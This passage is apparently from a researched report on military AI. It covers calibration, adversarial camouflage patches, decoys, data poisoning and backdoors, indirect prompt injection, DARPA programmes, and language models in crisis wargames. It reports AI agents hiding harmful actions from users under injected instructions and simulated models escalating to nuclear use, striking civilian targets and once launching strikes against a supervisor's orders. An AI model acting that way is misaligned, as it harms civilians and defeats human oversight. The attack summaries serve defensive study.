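Rescaling also cannot add information that the scores lack. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), rescaling models' confidence in the programs they had written reduced the errors in the probabilities, but the new scores were little better than predicting the average success rate for every program.

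Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single score. Engineers take labelled examples, measure how poorly the true label fits each one, and find the level of misfit that 90 per cent of the examples stay below. For a new picture, the software lists every label that fits at least that well. It might list only "launcher" for a clear picture, but both "launcher" and "lorry" for a blurred one.

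The list will contain the true label about 90 per cent of the time, provided that the new pictures and the examples come from the same distribution. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that the guarantee can fail when the distributions differ. Their method limits the damage but makes the lists longer. In a medical example, reported in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the lists contained the right answer for only 22 to 25 per cent of patients from a new population, against a target of 90 per cent. Users can detect such a drop only if they learn the right answers, which in war may arrive late or never.

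The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In the region with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, software could leave "launcher" off every list and still be right 99 per cent of the time.

A system can also abstain, which means passing its least confident cases to a person or holding fire. This helps only if the system tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Lehmann and colleagues found that, under heavy cloud, discarding the least confident 10 per cent of predictions barely improved accuracy, because many errors had high confidence scores. They think it may be more promising to monitor whether a network's internal features have drifted from those of its training data, although nobody has yet shown that this restores calibration.

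### What the doctrines require

The confidence mentioned in American rules is mostly that of officials, not machines. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense asks for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work, meaning the confidence officials gain from testing. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the previous version said "ensure" and called the new wording a softer requirement (Scharre, 2023). The new wording is also more realistic, since no test programme can ensure that a weapon will work.

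The directive does require a form of abstention. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its time, area and other limits must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. A drone with a jammed radio can only end the engagement, and a drone whose confidence scores are too high may not detect a reason to stop.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "calibrated trust", meaning that people trust a system as much as its performance deserves, among the things to test. It also warns that accuracy is misleading when events are rare, and recommends looking at precision, the share of alerts that are correct. But its section on classification metrics omits calibration error, so a test team could follow that section and never check whether predictions scored 0.9 are right 90 per cent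 of the time.

None of NATO's six principles deals specifically with uncertainty, although a strict certifier could treat calibration as part of reliability. The Chinese camera specifications described earlier limit errors, which is different from requiring calibrated confidence scores. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russia's 2022 concept, which is apparently secret, covers calibration.

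## Deception and attacks on AI systems

Unlike fog or snow, an enemy causes errors on purpose, chooses when they happen and repeats whatever works. A failure rate measured without an opponent therefore does not predict the rate with one. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on adapting civilian software research for defence, argues similarly that a certification case built on tests in normal conditions no longer holds once an enemy is present.

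An enemy can change how objects look, corrupt sensor signals, poison a system's training data, or hide instructions in text that a language model reads. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) lists altered appearance, poisoned data and malicious instructions as weaknesses that older machines do not have.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers, and each crew can choose among ten camouflage patterns. The first pattern hides 37 of the launchers from the detector and each of the other nine hides seven, with no overlap, so exactly one pattern hides each launcher. If the crews choose at random, the detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers on average. If the whole fleet must use the same pattern and the enemy picks the first, the detector finds 63 per cent. If each crew learns which pattern hides its own launcher and uses it, the detector finds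 none.

The first and last of these figures are the average and worst-case accuracy:

average accuracy = mean over x of [ mean over s in S of c(x, s) ]

worst-case accuracy = mean over x of [ minimum over s in S of c(x, s) ]

Here x is a launcher, S is the set of permitted changes, and c(x, s) is 1 if the detector is right about x after change s and 0 otherwise. Worst-case accuracy is the detector's accuracy under the most damaging permitted change.

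A detector's score means little unless testers sensibly choose S, the set of changes it is tested against. Every detector scores zero if S includes parking the launcher in a garage, but if S includes only slight changes of shade, a detector can score well and still miss a launcher that its crew has covered with a net.

Testers can also miss the most damaging change. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes roof decals designed to make software overlook vehicles seen from the air. Against one network, the first design worked on 0.5 per cent of simulated vehicles, compared with 0.3 per cent for an ordinary decal, so the network appeared immune. After the researchers fixed the method that searched for the pattern, the rate rose to 5.9 per cent. An attack may fail only because it was poorly designed, so the worst-case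 accuracy measured in a test is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Altered appearance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. A digital alteration can be a change to pixels too small for a person to notice, while a physical one is usually a printed patch or a coat of camouflage. Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said that a purpose-made sticker might lead software to mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

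Designers normally need access to the detector because they adjust the pattern according to how the detector responds. Without access, they have to design the pattern against a different model and hope it also works on the real detector.

The best evidence that such patterns can work outdoors comes from Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They put printed sheets, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the roofs of three real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's score for the presence of a car fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level from 40 metres, and to between 21 and 75 per cent from 60 metres. If a system showed only detections scoring at least 0.6, a car that normally scores 0.9 would disappear from the operator's screen if its score fell to a third of normal, but would stay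 visible if it fell to three-quarters.

Woo and Lee had full access to the detector, which used a 2018 design. Their results also show that simulation can mislead an attacker. A set of strips around the car was the most effective arrangement in simulation, where it cut the detector's scores by 86 per cent. Outdoors, the strips did worse than the roof patch, probably because small errors in placement and viewing angle mattered more.

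Shrestha and colleagues had much less success. They stuck decals on two die-cast toy vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, at distances equivalent to the heights they had simulated. The detector found the vehicle every time. If p is the decal's true success rate, the chance of 21 straight failures is (1 − p)²¹, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds 13.3 per cent, so the test could not rule out the 12.1 per cent the simulation had predicted. That limit assumes 21 independent trials, but the photographs came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35 per cent.

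Their simulations suggest that the decal works less well from greater heights because the camera no longer captures its fine detail. Against software that labels every pixel, it worked on 69 per cent of vehicles from heights of 19 to 30 metres but on 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. A zoom lens would restore some of the detail, so these heights cannot be applied directly to a military drone flying at several thousand metres.

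In a test on 24 simulated vehicles, printable patterns made for individual images succeeded every time, but a single pattern made for all the vehicles succeeded on 42 per cent. Striking pictures of attacks that erase a whole vehicle often show the first, easier case. The lower figure is more realistic because a launcher crew can't reprint its decal for each picture the enemy takes.

Results from other physical tests vary as widely. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches cut average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 on screen, but only to 0.90 once printed. Camouflage film on a 1:18 model vehicle succeeded 66 to 73 per cent of the time in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The 100 per cent success rate in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) came from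 a few samples, some of them images projected onto 3D-printed scenes. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that most studies sample only a few viewpoints or distances, so a high rate may hold for only a short part of a drone's flight.

Defenders can also remove some patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of patch, photographed from three to nine metres away. The patches fooled an undefended detector, but two existing defences effectively eliminated them. Another defence had done well in digital tests but tended to mistake people for patches, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to avoid hitting people.

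### Decoys and the sceptics' case

Sceptics reply that printed patterns are too fragile for war, and that armies should worry more about nets, paint and cheap decoys. Much of the evidence supports them. In Woo and Lee's simulations, average precision in detecting cars was 56 per cent with the roof uncovered, 20 per cent with a random pattern on it and 6 per cent with the optimised one. The random pattern was enough to cause most of the drop. Shrestha and colleagues likewise found that an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of their patterns' apparent success against detectors. A crew could get these benefits from an ordinary covering without knowing anything about the enemy's software.

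Decoys cause false detections. Their makers need to know only what the real target looks like to the enemy's sensors. If ten launchers stand among 40 decoys and a detector flags 90 per cent of each, it raises 45 alerts, of which only nine are for launchers. For most of its alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than nine decoys while still flagging nine launchers, and the decoys' makers could respond by building more.

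The war in Ukraine has shown that decoys can draw expensive weapons. The Washington Post, citing a Ukrainian official, reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had attracted at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russia flies cheap decoy drones alongside its attack drones to exhaust Ukrainian air defences. The Russians were finding the wooden launchers with drone video, and decoys can fool people as well as software. These cases therefore do not show whether recognition software is easier or harder to deceive than a person, and neither army appears to have published figures that separate software's mistakes from people's.

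The sceptics are less convincing when they assume that an enemy will not get hold of the software. Drones that choose their own targets crash or get shot down on enemy territory, and Ukrainian analysts have taken apart Russia's V2U. Good encryption may protect the recognition model on a captured drone, but if it doesn't, the enemy gains the access that Woo and Lee had. The enemy could then test patterns at leisure, and a pattern that worked on one drone would probably work on every drone with the same model.

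For now, a force with a limited testing budget should first test its systems against nets, ordinary paint and decoys, because every opponent can afford them. Twenty-one photographs of toys are too little evidence to dismiss printed patterns. The argument about fragility also applies only to objects that a camera has to see, so it does not cover poisoned data or hostile text, which do not rely on a printed pattern.

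### Corrupted sensor signals

An attacker can interfere with the signal instead of the object. The attacker can jam the signal or spoof it by replacing it with a false one, such as a satellite navigation signal that gives the wrong position. Turek described a subtler method, in which an attacker adds a noise pattern to sensor data so that the software misclassifies the data.

The attacker must reach the sensor with a transmitter or a light source, or break into the link that carries the data. Most laboratory studies skip this step. Shrestha and colleagues point out that attacks on image pixels require the attacker to alter the picture after the camera has taken it. These studies measure how sensitive a model is, but not how easily an enemy could exploit that sensitivity. An enemy who has broken into a drone's video link may also have simpler options, such as cutting the feed or replaying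 old footage.

Using several sensors makes deception harder if the enemy must fool all of them at once. A wooden decoy launcher with no engine appears cold on a thermal camera, so the enemy has to add a heater. But a second sensor helps only if the software detects when the two disagree and handles the disagreement sensibly.

Few published studies measure spoofing against complete military AI systems. The white paper on civilian research describes automated searches for dangerous test scenarios as ready to transfer to defence, but lists jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps.

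### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples from which a model learns. A crude attack adds wrong labels and makes the model worse overall, which testers have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a particular marking on a vehicle, and then makes the error that the attacker chose. If none of the 10,000 pictures in a test set contains the trigger, the model can score 95 per cent and still fail every time the enemy uses the trigger.

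To poison a model, an attacker must get material into its training data. This is difficult when a force trains a detector on its own classified images, though an attacker could work through the contractors who label them. It is much easier with commercial language models, which learn from text that anyone can publish online. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed hardly grew with model size. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. A subtler one, such as consistently playing down one country's troop movements, might be harder to plant.

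An enemy may also be able to poison a detector without breaking into any computer system, because it controls what the sensors record. If launcher crews leave decoys in the open for months, analysts may label images of them as launchers, and the detector will learn to find decoys. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied worry about such labelling errors. Rapid retraining on battlefield images helped the Americans in Ukraine, but it makes this problem worse because analysts have less time to check each label.

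Laboratory experiments have shown that AI systems can be poisoned, but no armed force appears to have published a case of an enemy poisoning a fielded targeting system. This offers little reassurance, because the errors caused by a successful backdoor might look like ordinary mistakes.

### Hostile instructions in text

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language-model agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's, because it receives both as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Military agents are exposed because a large part of intelligence work is reading what the enemy writes, and an agent that summarises captured documents cannot avoid reading them.

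*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an urgent deadline as read and left it out of its summary, so the user saw nothing wrong.

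About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded, and every model sometimes failed. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. They also saw the agent's response and could try again, whereas an enemy who plants a document may never learn what happened to it. But an enemy can plant many documents. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

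Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Over 200 attacks, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. If each attack had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks evidently withstood repeated attack.

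Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic measured no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, finding no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3 per cent. An enemy would also look for attacks that the sample left out. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks, adapted to particular defences, have beaten some defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

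None of these tests used a military agent with access to military data. Their main lesson for commanders is to limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. An agent that can only write a summary does less damage when it is fooled than one that can also assign a drone to a target.

### DARPA's programmes

DARPA's first large effort against such attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, earlier defences worked only against particular attacks, and earlier tests used simplistic measures with little relevance to security. The programme aimed for broader defences and tested them in more realistic scenarios. Its researchers released a virtual test platform, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of photographs of physical patches.

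GARD was winding down by March 2024, when Turek said it had built state-of-the-art defences and had given some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He gave no figures for how well they protect a fielded system.

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from the premise that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have typically tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than those of a battlefield, and nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. This is reason to doubt claims that adversarial patches will cripple military AI, as well as claims that it is safe from them.

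SABER, a DARPA programme, is building a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack autonomous ground vehicles and then drones. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced that the programme would last 24 months. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the team was to spend nine months on ground vehicles, after four months of planning, before moving on to drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

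The design addresses several faults of laboratory studies. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor, such as a drone's ordinary and thermal cameras, and will receive different amounts of information about its targets so that DARPA can see how much difference access makes.

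No SABER results appear to have been made public by early December 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that covers physical attacks and field tests and could run until 2028. Hegseth's AI projects had six months to produce demonstrations, so some may be in use long before SABER finishes. SABER also concentrates on vehicles and drones, so testing the language-model agents in Hegseth's plans is largely left to others.

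### What the doctrines say about attack

Of the four powers' published texts, the American directive on autonomous weapons comes closest to requiring worst-case accuracy. Its tests must include "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which are in effect the set of changes an attacker is permitted to make. But an agent that reads hostile text and only recommends a strike can fall outside the directive. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing warns that models' sensitivity to small changes in input makes it hard to generalise from any particular test.

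Hegseth's 2026 strategy relies on updating software faster than the enemy can adapt. This is a sensible defense against new paint and decoys, provided somebody notices the errors they cause, but a poor one against poisoned training data, because each update gives the enemy another chance to influence what the model learns.

NATO's 2021 strategy calls for allies to protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. Britain requires proof that AI is secure, so a project team should have to test its system against attacks as well as bad weather.

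Chinese military theory is clearer about attack than defence. The PLA's plan to paralyse an enemy by striking radars and command posts would also deprive the enemy's AI of data, even without deceiving its algorithms. Public sources on defence contain little beyond the engineers' warnings, which do not bind the PLA.

Russia's public sources deal mostly with jamming. Drones that guide themselves are harder to jam because they don't need a radio link, but if they also pick their own targets, no operator is watching when one attacks a decoy.

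## Language models in planning and crisis decisions

A target detector has a narrow task, such as identifying whether a vehicle is a launcher, and testers can check the result. Armed forces want to use language models for broader questions, such as whether and how to strike the launcher. Many of these questions have no agreed right answer, so researchers instead assess whether a plan would work, whether a model gives the same advice when asked again, how readily it recommends force and how its choices compare with people's.

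### From situation report to recommendation

Hegseth's Agent Network is supposed to help with everything from campaign planning to the kill chain. An earlier programme, Thunderforge, shows more clearly what the planning involves. The Pentagon awarded it in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a system that would take in large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and test courses of action (outlines of which forces should do what and when) in automated wargames. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make the decisions. The first users would be the American headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

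*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes the steps such software would follow, but does not describe a tested product. The software first builds a picture of the terrain and the enemy's forces, and uses it to predict what the enemy will do. It then works out what the mission requires, develops several courses of action, tests them in simulation and recommends one. Park and colleagues warn that a mistake in the first step carries through to the last. If a detector has mistaken a decoy for a launcher, the software will plan as if the launcher were real.

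A language model produces a recommendation by predicting text. It receives the situation report, the commander's instructions and any supporting documents as one long passage, which may include instructions that an enemy has planted. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats until the recommendation is complete.

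A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each pick, so the same report can lead to different advice on different occasions. Suppose that after the words "We recommend" a model gives "negotiations" a probability of 60 per cent, "sanctions" 30 per cent and "strikes" 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it picks "strikes" one time in ten. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which cuts "strikes" to about 2 per cent. Near zero, the model almost always picks "negotiations". This process does not check whether the aircraft in a plan have enough fuel, so developers have to add other software to do that.

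### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most favourable figures for AI planning come from the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three experiments that the U.S. Air Force ran in 2025. In the first, in April, developers worked alongside experienced operators for two weeks in Las Vegas to build prototype software for fast-moving battles, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

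In the second, in August, people and software planned strikes on a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Major General Robert Claude. That makes the software about 400 times as fast per plan. But he added that the AI plans were not necessarily fully viable, as Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reported.

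The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out that the Air Force's own announcements were more enthusiastic. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The same article said the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The general's caution is compatible with these figures, because at 70 per cent validity three recommendations in ten are unusable, and the 90 per cent figure is an estimate of what a repair would achieve.

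Generating many solutions is also less useful than it seems. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent one minute checking each would need five hours per problem. The software saves time only if officers can find a good plan among the 300 faster than a staff could write one.

The third experiment had the best results. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tasks included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel (Breaking Defense, 2026).

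This is evidence that software can beat people at a defined planning task. However, the Air Force compared its best tool with typical human performance, which makes the software look better. A buyer would also want to know how the weaker tools did, how many plans the evaluators judged and whether staff normally get longer than 19 minutes. Language models also account for only part of the results. Osborn (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiments, mentioned language models and agents among the tools, but that a colleague also credited "solid coding".

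DASH tested how to carry out an assigned task. Carrying out a tactically valid plan could still start a war, and researchers have studied that danger in simulated crises.

### The first crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All the countries in a game used the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, each country could choose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. They ran ten games for each combination of model and scenario, or 150 in total.

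To measure escalation, the researchers sorted actions into six levels of severity and gave each action a score of 2ˣ − 4, where x is its level from 1 to 6. De-escalation scored −2, posturing 4, non-nuclear violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A country's daily score was the sum of the scores for its actions that day.

All the models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the course of a game. In some games the average score rose by more than half in a single turn. When the game began without a crisis, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. GPT-4-Base had not received the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 7 per cent of its actions.

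The average scores can mislead because a model that takes more actions collects more points. In the games without an initial crisis, GPT-4 scored 9.78 with no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat scored 4.44 despite some violent attacks, including nuclear ones. The counts of violent actions are therefore more informative than the score. Rivera and colleagues included no human players, so their experiment could not show whether people would have done better under the same rules.

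*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a fictional crisis near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each set-up, simulating a team's discussion and decisions. The game had 21 possible actions over two moves.

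GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the experts'. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were further from the experts. With only 48 human teams, the study may have missed small differences in these actions too. The models were not consistently more warlike than the experts. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let a new AI weapon pick targets automatically.

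The models were worst at representing different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others, and the choices did not differ significantly. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another. This is a serious weakness for a staff using a model to predict how a particular enemy leader would react, although the models tested are now old.

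In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models write their own advice on a similar crisis instead of choosing from a list of actions. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 possible pairs and repeated this 20 times for each model. Their inconsistency score runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and reordering sentences gave 0.17, so they took 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed. All five models' answers differed far more than rewording could explain.

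A good staff offers a commander several options, so different answers from a model aren't necessarily bad. But a commander who asks the model only once sees one answer and has no way of knowing that another attempt would have given different advice. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully solve the problem. Shrivastava and colleagues found that, at that setting, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more variation in most models than chance had caused at a temperature of 1.

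### Newer models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

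In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Threats of a strategic nuclear attack rank above tactical use on this ladder, so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a random accident built into the simulation raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

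Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear rung in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who ran only games without deadlines would have called the model restrained. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The rules probably account for much of the escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore tended to lose territory, while a side that used nuclear weapons could still win. People might have escalated under these rules too, but Payne had no human players. The games are good evidence that current training does not stop models from choosing nuclear escalation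 when a game rewards it, but not of how often models would recommend it to a president who stood to lose cities.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and added sentences about the danger it faced, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt five times to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and shuffled the options each time. They collected about 380,000 answers.

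Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

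Models often gave different answers to the same prompt. On average, a model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, with full agreement on 72 per cent of prompts, but it recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent). It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

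The number of decisions in each game can explain part of the gap between a rate below 2 per cent and Payne's results. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.981³¹). The rest of the gap may come from differences in the rules and models, pressure from an opponent who is also escalating, and how Payne counted threats.

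Researchers have also compared current models' choices with those of non-experts. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and options as teams of American university students. The four simulations covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the same as random picks would have achieved (17 to 33 per cent, as each decision offered three to six options).

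The models' explanations in these simulations mostly emphasized cooperation and stability, but all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students escalated too. An officer who reads only a model's explanations could therefore underestimate how severe its recommendations are.

Other work suggests that the problem persisted in newer models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models newer than Rivera's. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

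### Whether users can reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that the alarm is excessive because users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated Rivera's game without an initial crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They expected the model to escalate readily, which would make it a hard test of their remedies. They ran ten games for each change and scored them using Rivera's method.

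Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.96. Lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48 per cent, to 3.33. The researchers then returned the temperature to 1 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to think privately about how to balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted reaction reduced it by 28 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation reduced it by 57 per cent, to 2.76.

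Either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation prompt cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent, and the prompt eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They think governments will use the models anyway, so practical advice on using them well is more useful than warnings. They also expect more capable models and more sophisticated methods to do better still.

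This useful result exposes a weakness in the earlier studies, which mostly tested models without trying to steer them. A force that fields a planning tool will write the tool's instructions and can choose its settings. The remedies also require almost no extra resources.

But the evidence is thin, since it covers only one small model. Even with the best prompt, the countries still escalated as the game went on, reaching an average score of 6.5 on the last day. No nuclear attack occurred in ten games, but that result is statistically consistent with an attack in up to about a quarter of games. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always recommends backing down would get an excellent score, but it would be a bad adviser to a country facing invasion.

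The other experiments suggest a deeper problem, which is that wording can push a model toward escalation as well as away from it. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, one model, DeepSeek, chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues gave it three presidential priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The other two were to protect American lives and ships, and these may have influenced the model more. In a real crisis, the prompt will probably mention threats, deadlines and lives at risk, even if its designers have added sentences to discourage escalation. Testers would need to check that those sentences still work alongside such details.

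### Choosing targets

Drinkall tested whether models would follow the basic rule in the law of war that forces must distinguish between military targets and civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games of 14 turns, ten in each of three regions. Six imaginary countries fought an air war, and each could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

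Llama struck at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per game, about 1.4 per cent of the maximum of 252 actions that the six countries together could take. An error rate that looks tolerable for a single decision can therefore lead to a breach in most campaigns. The region made little difference, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than the theatre.

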